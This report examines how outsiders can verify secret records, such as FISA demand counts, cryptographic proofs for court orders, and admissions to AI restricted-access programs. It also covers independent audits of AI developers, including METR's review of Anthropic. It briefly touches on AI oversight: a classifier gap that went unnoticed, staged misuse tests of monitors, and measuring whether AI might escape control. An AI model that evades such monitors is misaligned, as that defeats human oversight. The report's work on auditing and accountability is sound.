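When the US government demands customer data from a company for a national security investigation, it can forbid the company to tell anyone. The company is allowed to publish only a rough total of these demands, because an exact total could show where the government is looking. AI developers have a similar problem, since even a total can reveal a participant. Cryptography can let outsiders check some claims about secret records without seeing the records, but it can't show that the records are complete.

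### Ranges that start at zero

The FBI can demand some customer records from a company with a national security letter. For other data, including the content of messages, it uses orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), many of which need approval from a court that meets in secret. Until 2014, even the number of demands a company had received was classified. The government relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden leaked secret documents in 2013, and Congress put a version of the new policy into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Companies can now choose one of four formats for publishing these numbers, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarized in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023).

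| What the company counts | Width of the range | How often it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, content orders and other orders, with some further detail | 1,000 | Twice a year |
| Letters, content orders and other orders | 500 | Twice a year |
| All demands combined | 250 | Twice a year |
| All demands combined | 100 | Once a year |

The lowest range always includes zero, so a company that received no demands in a year and one that received 90 can both report 0–99. Users can't tell from this range whether the government has asked for anyone's data. The law lets a company and the government agree on a different format, according to FindLaw's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, so the company can publish a more detailed report if officials consent.

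### Twitter's lawsuit

In April 2014 Twitter asked the FBI to review a draft report on the demands Twitter had received in the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact numbers. It also gave narrower ranges that started at 1, such as 1–24 for all demands combined, which would have shown whether there had been any. The FBI replied that these details were classified, but it was willing to let Twitter write that the demands affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users.

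Twitter sued that October. A district court at first found that the government hadn't justified the restrictions, but changed its mind after reading more detailed classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the government in March 2023, more than nine years after the period the report covered.

Jay Tabb, an FBI official, gave the main public explanation. Changes in the numbers would show whether the FBI was paying more attention to Twitter, and the type of demand would show what kind of data it was collecting. For example, if the total rose from zero to five after a group of spies moved to Twitter, they might guess that the FBI had found them. Tabb also expected other companies to publish exact numbers if Twitter won. Terrorists and spies could then compare platforms and choose the one with the least surveillance.

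The judges relied mainly on the classified evidence, which Twitter's lawyers never saw. One of them had passed a background investigation, but the government decided that this lawyer had no "need to know". The court held that Twitter had no constitutional right to the evidence. In a bid protest, by contrast, a losing company's lawyers can read confidential parts of the winner's bid. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the decision "a new low" in judges' deference to government secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to review the Ninth Circuit ruling.

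### The government's own totals

The government publishes more precise figures about itself. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, estimates that those agencies targeted 349,823 foreigners in 2025 under Section 702 of FISA, which allows surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. That was 20% more than in 2024. Some other figures are very small. For example, in 2025 the secret court issued one order for a device that records whom a target contacts, and the order had one target.

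A national total of one is less revealing than a company's total of one because it doesn't show which company received the order. AI developers could similarly publish a combined total for several programs, which would make it harder to connect a change in the total with any one program.

The FBI can also search some of the Section 702 data for information about "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and some companies. A search might use a name, phone number or email address. The first two rows of the table come from Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times*, except the figure without duplicates, which comes from ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The other figures come from ODNI's annual report and also exclude duplicates.

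| Year to November | FBI searches for US persons |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly 3.4 million |
| 2022 | About 204,000, or 119,383 without duplicates |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A few large batches of searches in 2021 account for much of the drop after that year, so the drop overstates any improvement. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) attributes about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches to these batches, which the FBI ran to look for possible victims of foreign hackers. The Justice Department found that the batches followed the rules. The counting method also inflates the totals. If a batch contains 49 searches for foreigners and one for a US person, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for US persons.

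### Searches that the totals didn't reveal

In May 2023 the government released an April 2022 opinion in which the secret court described improper FBI searches. In one, FBI staff looked for a person thought to have been at the US Capitol during the January 6, 2021 riot, with no "analytical, investigative or evidentiary purpose", according to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence for information*. An analyst also ran 13 searches to see whether suspected rioters had foreign ties. Fox News reported that another batch of searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

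A second opinion, released that July, showed that the FBI had searched for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. The judge had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a local police chief, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023).

The totals could not have shown any of this. A search for a senator adds one to the count, just as a search for a genuine hacking victim does. The law also exempted the FBI from reporting its searches until April 2024, although the government voluntarily published figures for 2021 onward.

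Justice Department lawyers found violations by examining individual searches and the reasons for them. They check samples from FBI field offices and report problems to the court. In October 2021 the court extended its yearly review of the Section 702 program so the government could provide more information about the FBI's violations, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*.

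This process had weaknesses too. FBI staff were supposed to write down the facts that justified a search, but they mostly chose a broad reason from a menu, according to the FISC's *Order In Response To Querying Violations* (2021). A menu choice such as "foreign intelligence" gives a reviewer little to check. The department could examine only some of the searches. The public also had to wait about 13 months to read the April 2022 opinion.

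An AI developer could avoid the first weakness by asking participants to explain sensitive requests in their own words. A reviewer could then compare the explanation with what the participant did. An explanation like "testing the billing server of our client, under a contract signed on May 3" would be easy to check, unlike "authorized testing", which would fit almost any attack.

Inconsistent totals can occasionally reveal a violation. For the year to November 2024, ODNI reported 113 searches made to meet legal duties to disclose evidence, but 114 searches for evidence of a crime in which FBI staff opened the results. The second number should not have been larger than the first, and ODNI explained in a note that the extra search had broken the rules. Without the note, readers would have known that something was wrong but not what it was.

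### How a total gives away a participant

Suppose the invented program from the start of this report publishes quarterly counts of participants in each industry. It reports three water utilities in March and four in June. In May, an engineer at a water utility mentions at a conference that the company has been using the model. That remark alone might mean that a consultant had used the model for the utility, but together with the rise from three to four, it exposes the utility as a participant.

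Corrections can leak information in the same way. ODNI's 2026 report counts 14,174 requests to reveal the names of US persons in intelligence reports, but the total omits one agency's figures, which ODNI plans to add next year. Anyone could then subtract the old total from the new one to learn how many requests that agency received, unless ODNI changes other agencies' figures at the same time.

Publishing the range 0–9 would hide the new utility, since both three and four fall within it. But a water regulator most needs to know whether the program includes any water utilities, and 0–9 wouldn't show that. The developer could report zero separately and use 1–9 for small numbers, which would help the regulator but also tell attackers when no utility had access.

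Another option is to add random noise to each total before publishing it. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually small and equally likely to raise or lower the total. At a scale of 1, its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2, or about 1.4.

| | 3 water utilities | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 3 | 200 |
| Range | 1–9 | 200–209 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4, or 47% of the total | 1.4, or 0.7% of the total |

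Noise therefore works well for the program's overall size but badly for the number of water utilities in it. A reader who saw "4" couldn't tell whether the true number was three, four or five. A range is at least certain to contain the true number.

Noise limits what an attacker can learn from a published total, even with help from other sources. One participant changes the true total by one, so with Laplace noise of scale 1, any published number is at most *e* times (about 2.7 times) as likely with the utility in the program as without it. If an attacker initially thought there was a 50% chance that the utility had joined, the noisy total could raise that to at most 73%, while exact totals could raise it to 100%.

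This protection weakens with each report. After four quarterly totals with fresh noise, the limit rises from 73% to 98%. The developer could keep it at 73% for the whole year by using noise of scale 4, but the typical error would then be almost six, about twice the number of water utilities. Publishing once a year would be better for such a small group.

Noise also gives a dishonest developer an excuse. If it reported eight water utilities and the true number later turned out to be three, it could blame the noise. Outsiders would need evidence that the noise was chosen at random.

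### Two programs with the same admission rates

Even with exact totals, outsiders may not be able to answer the question they care about. The invented program admitted 24% of its large applicants and 10% of its small ones. The next table shows two possible cases, which differ in how many applicants met the security requirements.

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 700 | 300 |
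| Admitted | 170 | 30 |
| **Version A:** met the requirements | 340 | 60 |
| Admission rate among those | 50% | 50% |
| **Version B:** met the requirements | 340 | 150 |
| Admission rate among those | 50% | 20% |

In version A, the developer treated qualified large and small firms equally. In version B, a qualified large firm was two and a half times as likely to get in as a qualified small one. An outsider who sees only the overall rates can't tell these versions apart.

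Publishing the number of qualified applicants would help, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's count. Even if version A were true, a small firm could object that the requirements were needlessly hard for small companies to meet, or suspect that the developer had checked small firms' documents more strictly.

### Three cryptographic tools

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for checking secret surveillance orders. The system combines three tools that could also be useful for AI access programs.

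**Commitments** bind their owner to a record without revealing it. Anthropic's public ledger uses them for software flaws, but a list of participants needs more care because there are few possible names. If a developer published a plain hash of each participant's name, an attacker could hash the name of every water utility in the country and look for matches. Frankle and colleagues prevent this by adding a long random string to the record before hashing it. The owner later reveals both the string and the record.

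**Zero-knowledge proofs** show that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that their colors differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

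A computer can do something similar for statements about data. With the type of proof used in the 2018 system, the person making the claim publishes a short file, and anyone can run a program to check it without asking repeated questions.

**Secure multiparty computation** lets several organizations calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three AI developers have three, five and nine water utilities in their programs and want to publish the total. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to that number, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two developers.

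| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 14 | −20 | 9 | 3 |
| Developer B | −7 | 30 | −18 | 5 |
| Developer C | 11 | 2 | −4 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | −13 | 17 |

Each developer adds up the pieces in its own column and publishes only that sum. The three sums give the correct total of 17. Real systems use a type of arithmetic in which a single piece reveals nothing about the original number.

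The total can still reveal information, since Developer A can subtract its own three utilities and learn that the other developers have 14 between them. This simple method also counts a utility twice if it takes part in two programs. The developers could remove duplicates with a more complicated calculation, but they would all need to identify each utility in the same way.

### A system for secret court orders

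Frankle and colleagues designed their system for ordinary criminal investigations, in which US judges often keep surveillance orders secret. Some orders stay secret long after the need has passed because the court forgets about them. The system adds cryptography to a proposal by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, to attach a public cover sheet to each secret order with basic facts such as the type of crime and the date when the secrecy should end.

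It has four parties: judges, law enforcement agencies, companies that hold the data, and the public. The designers assume that judges record their orders honestly, but that agencies and companies may cheat. Everyone can read a public log, and nobody can delete or change an entry. The process works like this:

1. An agency asks a judge for permission to get a suspect's data. If the judge agrees, the judge posts a commitment to the order and the date when its secrecy ends.
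2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order from a judge.
3. The company checks the order and the log before handing over any data. It then posts a commitment to what it provided, with a proof that this was no more than the order allowed.
4. Every few months the courts use multiparty computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google. Each judge splits the figures into 12 pieces and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts, which do the calculation.
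5. When the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the judge to reveal the order and check it against the original commitment.

In 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The proof in step 2 could have exposed such forgery. A forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof.

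The team's software proves less than the full design is meant to. It can show that two hidden records match, for example that a judge's order and an agency's request contain the same email address. It can also show that a request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one. It doesn't show that the judge had a good reason to approve the surveillance.

The team measured the cost on a single computer with 16 processor cores.

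| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with a known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |

These computing requirements are small for something a court would do a few times a year. More complicated totals took much longer, with a count of the judges who had issued more than a certain number of orders taking tens of minutes in the larger tests. The team used random data and simulated the judges on one machine, so the results don't show how well the system would work with real court staff and slow internet connections.

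The proofs also require a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several institutions can carry out the setup together, and the proofs are then safe as long as at least one of them behaves honestly and destroys its part of the secret. The cryptocurrency Zcash set up its zero-knowledge proofs this way.

### Proofs about the invented program

The developer in the invented program could first publish precise admission rules. It would then post a cryptographic commitment to each of the 1,000 applications, including the applicant's size, industry and evidence. After deciding each application, it would post another commitment to the decision and the reasons. It could then prove statements about all the records together without revealing them.

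| Claim | Statement the developer could prove | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least two participants are on a regulator's list of the 20 largest water utilities | Whether they use the model effectively |
| Fairness | Among applicants that met the requirements, the admission rates of large and small firms differ by less than five percentage points | Whether the developer judged the requirements fairly |
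| Misuse controls | Staff reviewed every recorded warning within 24 hours | What the monitoring missed |

The fairness statement would distinguish version A from version B without revealing how many firms of each size had qualified. The developer could prove it in version A but not in version B, where it would be false. Outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious if the developer refused to provide the proof.

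A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, so the developer must choose that statement carefully. Proving that the program had exactly three water utilities in March and exactly four in June would expose the new participant, just as publishing the totals would. Proving that it had at least two in each quarter would reveal much less. If the developer instead added noise to the totals, it could prove that it had done so correctly, using random numbers it hadn't chosen itself.

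The timing of the commitments could also leak information. If a new entry appeared on the day a utility signed its contract, an attacker might connect the two. Frankle and colleagues similarly worried that a criminal might notice that a judge in a quiet district had posted an order. The developer could post entries in weekly batches and include empty ones that look the same as the rest.

The fairness proof would take longer than the proofs the team measured, because it would have to examine all 1,000 applications instead of comparing two records. If a comparison takes a few seconds and the time grows in proportion, a rough guess is that the proof would take half an hour. The developer would need to run it only once a quarter.

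Many admission decisions depend on judgment, which is a harder problem. Software can check whether a firm has a certificate less than a year old, but it can't easily check whether the firm has a "legitimate" need for the model. For criteria like this, the developer could prove only that a particular employee had approved the application.

Officials can even prove that their decisions followed a secret rule. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed cryptographic tools for laws that the public can't read. US officials could similarly release a cryptographic commitment to the unpublished framework on trusted AI partners and prove that their decisions complied with it. This would show that they hadn't changed the rules to suit an applicant. But a secret rule that admitted only the developers' largest customers would also pass this test, so publishing the rules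 would still be much better.

### Participants missing from the log

The main objection to all these proofs is that they depend on complete and accurate records. The developer could admit a 201st participant, such as a favored customer or a spy agency, without recording it, or record a consulting firm as a water utility, and every proof would still be valid. The US pathogen register has the same weakness, because it omits laboratories that never register.

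Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events. Their system relies partly on the parties watching one another. If an agency sends a company a request that isn't in the log, the company can tell a judge. If the agency and the company are working together, however, they can record nothing, and the system would then depend on a judge noticing the gap if the data came up in a trial.

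Fewer people could notice a false record in an AI access program than in a system of surveillance orders. The developer usually receives the applications, makes the decisions and runs the model, so no one plays the role of the independent judge who posts the original order. Refused applicants could help if each one received a receipt with the random string for its own entry. They could then check that the developer had recorded their applications correctly and complain if it hadn't, but a secret participant would have no reason to complain.

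The best reply to the objection is to connect the log to the model, so that the servers would refuse requests from any account not in the log. The developer could still sign a secret contract with a 201st participant, but that participant couldn't use the model until the developer added it to the log, and every later proof would then include it.

Web browsers already use a version of this idea. Chrome and Safari generally reject a website's security certificate unless it comes with evidence that the issuer submitted it to public logs. This makes it hard to issue a fake certificate for a bank without the bank being able to find out. The issuer can't turn this check off because the browser performs it.

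In an AI access program, the developer controls the servers and could turn the check off, so outsiders would need evidence that it was running. Some computer chips can produce a signed record of the software they are running, which a participant's computer could compare with a public list. Apple adopted this approach in 2024 for some AI requests, which an iPhone sends only to servers that can show they are running publicly listed software. Apple's system protects users' data and doesn't control who may use a model, but a developer could adapt the method.

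Even then, the developer might run a second copy of the model on servers without the check. A participant's computer could confirm that the server it was using followed the rules, but it couldn't search for other servers. Someone would have to account for every copy of the model, including any on cloud companies' computers and any the developer's staff use.

The check also applies to accounts rather than to the people who use them. The intruders who reached Mythos in April got in through a vendor, and a thief using a recorded account would pass the check just as its owner would. Security companies that build a restricted model into their products may serve thousands of customers through a single account. The developer could require a separate entry for each customer, or at least record how many there are.

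Finally, a server can't verify that a company recorded as a water utility actually supplies water, so someone has to check the evidence behind the entry. An outside reviewer could compare a random sample of the records with company registers and operating permits, then sign an attestation that the records are true.

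## Independent reviewers inside AI companies

An outside reviewer who has read a company's records can sign an attestation about them. Readers can't see the records, so the attestation's value depends on who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and what standard the reviewer applied. By late 2026, Anthropic was letting outside reviewers study a lot of its internal data to examine the risks of its models and the speed of its research, but nobody had publicly attested to how it chose participants for its restricted access programs.

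### What a security audit checks

Many software companies already buy an attestation called a SOC 2 report because business customers want one before handing over data. An accounting firm checks the rules and technical measures that protect the company's systems (its "controls") against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add other topics, such as privacy.

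A Type 1 report covers whether the controls exist and are well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. Suppose a company's rule is to close employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the company has the rule and a process for following it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also gets a list of everyone who left during the period, picks a sample and looks up when each person's account was closed. If two of 25 accounts in the sample stayed open for a month, the report lists them.

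An AI developer's controls can also exist without working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier. An auditor might have caught it by testing the classifiers every month, but not by only confirming that they existed.

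SOC 2 reports have weaknesses too. The company chooses and pays the auditor, decides which systems to include, and writes its own controls. It can also exclude a vendor's controls if the report discloses this. The intruders who reached Mythos in April got in through a vendor, so an audit with that exclusion could have found nothing wrong. The public rarely sees a full report, because companies usually share it only with customers who sign a nondisclosure agreement.

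### METR's study of Anthropic's research speed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares the terms of that work with those of a typical SOC 2 audit.

| | SOC 2, Type 2 | METR's assessment |
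|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | The company |
| Who pays | The company | No fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| What the reviewer sees | Records of the controls in scope | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests |
| Standard | Published criteria | METR's own methods and judgment |
| Who can read the result | Mostly customers | Everyone, apart from Anthropic's redactions |

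Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The team studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that METR also saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main statistical estimate, based on a combined score from many tests, was 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

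Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but couldn't discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

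Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had intended to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that the check was dropped, so readers at least know that the question is open.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

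In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than double. METR also read the private version, where the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

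The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but someone who read only the public version would probably have assumed that Anthropic was well below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 that it had done so.

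In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but found that its evidence didn't adequately support that conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

These disagreements are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it's shown. They also show why a reviewer needs the private records, since nobody could have found the difference between the two versions by reading only one. But neither of METR's November publications examined how Anthropic selects participants, so neither is evidence that the selection is fair or covers the right organizations.

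### Different terms for different reviews

Anthropic's power over METR's publications has varied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic changed its approach, and based it only on the company's internal risk report.

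On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six people received company hardware and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This is a big improvement over a right to block the whole review, but a company that can redact the evidence can still strongly influence how convincing the result is.

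### Proposals for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make it easier to tell thorough audits from superficial ones. The first level involves time-limited audits of particular systems. The fourth requires continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR had deep access to Anthropic, but its assessment falls well short of the fourth level because METR relied on data Anthropic supplied.

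In a first-level audit of an access program, the auditor might compare a sample of admission files with the published rules. A fourth-level audit would also require confirming that the developer had not left any participants off the list, for instance by accounting for every copy of the model. Few developers would accept a fourth-level audit today, but they could at least state which level they had paid for.

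The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing the same thing by independent methods. A reviewer of misuse controls could do both by reading the developer's monitoring logs to see whether staff followed up on warnings, and staging misuse from a test account to see whether the monitors produce a warning.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. She's probably right about that risk, but her objection is weaker for admissions. Whether an applicant submitted the required certificate is an ordinary factual question, and accountants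 have checked similar ones for decades.

### Assessors for the June order

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes to how the US government carries out the June executive order. The first concerns the classified hacking test. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

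These centers already have secure facilities and staff who understand AI and hacking. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The centers would therefore be more independent of OpenAI and Anthropic than of the officials whose standards they would assess.

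The second change would help excluded organizations more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A reviewer could then check the government's choices against those criteria, which would be more specific than the order's general aims. The proposal doesn't assign this review to the research centers, but Congress could assign it to cleared government auditors.

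### Legal requirements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside evaluators. They must also report how much these evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. As passed in 2025, the law didn't require developers to hire outside evaluators. A stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required an outside audit every year.

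The California law treats a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it. So a release to 50 vetted companies would seem to require a report, even if the public couldn't use the model. The report would cover the model's risks, but it wouldn't need to include the developer's reasons for choosing those companies. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules.

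The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to examine a model. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025, calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The code lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to make a model safer. An evaluator could therefore ask whether an access program reduces misuse, but the code doesn't call for checking whether similar applicants get the same answer.

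None of these laws requires an outside reviewer to check coverage or fairness. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Its sponsors could extend the audits to access programs.

### How many files to read

A reviewer rarely has time to read every file, and the size of the sample limits what an attestation can claim. Suppose that 10 of the invented program's 200 participant files are defective, perhaps because they lack proof of a background check. The reviewer picks 30 files at random. The chance that the first defective file is outside the sample is 170 in 200. If it is, the chance for the second is 169 in 199, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is:

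170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

The reviewer therefore finds at least one defective file about 81% of the time. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Defective files among 200 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 28% | 51% |
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | More than 99.9% |

If all 30 files are in order, the reviewer still can't attest that all 200 are. Even if 17 were defective, a sample of 30 would include none of them more than 5% of the time, so the reviewer could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 17 were defective. By the same reasoning, the Commerce Department audit that found no violations in 76 export licenses could have missed nearly 700 licenses with violations among the 17,801, assuming its sample was random.

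A random sample can easily miss a single favor for an important customer, so the reviewer should also read every file in which the developer made an exception to its rules. The reviewer should check every member of small groups too, such as the program's three water utilities, because a random sample of 30 would miss all three 61% of the time.

The sample must also come from a complete list. A reviewer could compare the participant list with billing records and the accounts that had used the model, which might reveal anyone missing. Cryptographic proofs about a committed list can't reveal who was left off it.

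### A model attestation

Suppose the invented program is version A, which admitted half of the qualified large firms and half of the qualified small firms. After six months, an independent reviewer might sign the following statements.

| Claim | What the reviewer would state | What the reviewer would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | On June 30, at least two participants were on the regulator's list of the 20 largest water utilities. Each had used the model in at least three of the past six months. | Checked operating permits and usage records for every participant listed as a water utility |
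| Fairness | Among applicants that met the published requirements, the admission rates of large and small firms differed by less than five percentage points. | Rechecked all 240 small firms that the developer had judged unqualified, and 30 random participant files |
| Misuse controls | From January 1 to June 30, staff reviewed 58 of 60 sampled warnings within 24 hours. Monitors caught 17 of 20 staged attempts at misuse. | Picked warnings from all six months and staged the attempts from ordinary-looking accounts |

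The fairness claim needs more than a sample of 30 because a few mistakes could make it false. The developer judged 60 small firms qualified and admitted 30 of them. If it had wrongly failed seven others, the true admission rate for qualified small firms would be 30 out of 67, or about 45%, and the gap would be slightly more than five points. A random sample of 30 from the 240 failed firms would have only a 61% chance of including at least one of those seven.

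Like a Type 2 report, the statement on misuse controls covers a period and includes failures. The two late reviews and three missed attempts make it more believable than perfect scores would. But the test was small, and catching 17 of 20 attempts is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The reviewer should also describe the staged attempts in general terms, because subtle attacks are harder to catch than crude ones.

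The attestation should name the reviewer and disclose who chose them, what they were paid and which records the developer refused to show. None of this would identify a participant. The public could read the whole attestation, and regulators could see the detailed findings in confidence.

### Dependence on the client

A reviewer who wants more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but it has worked with five major AI companies, which have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

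METR's best answers to this objection are disclosure and a record of public disagreement. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These rules help with a single reviewer but still let the developer choose the reviewer. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could appoint the reviewers.

Some of the obvious reviewers have another conflict of interest because they take part in an access program. Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models, is a partner in OpenAI's program. So is PwC, one of the world's largest audit firms. A participant shouldn't judge whether the developer was right to reject the participant's competitors. A developer could exclude participants and their close business partners from reviewing admissions, although this would leave fewer firms with the right skills.

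### Redaction

A reviewer who can't show the evidence is asking the public to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions in METR's November assessment as a condition of getting it, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. This would let a second group check METR's judgment without giving competitors the evidence.

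Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. An attestation about admissions should also need fewer redactions than a study of research methods, because its main findings are rates and counts. A developer that redacted the share of qualified small firms it had admitted would find it hard to argue that this protected a participant.

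### A scope that is too narrow

Companies can advertise an audit of one thing as if it covered everything. A customer who hears that independent reviewers have had employee-like access to Anthropic might assume they also checked the access program. METR carefully described the scope of its review, but news stories and sales presentations can easily leave that description out.

A developer could reduce the problem by publishing the list of questions before the review starts. If the developer later withdrew a question, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power, outsiders would notice even if the reviewer wasn't free to mention it. In the final attestation, the reviewer could answer each question with "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "not examined". Anthropic and OpenAI are among the six companies that agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, so they could include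 questions about program admissions on the list from the start.
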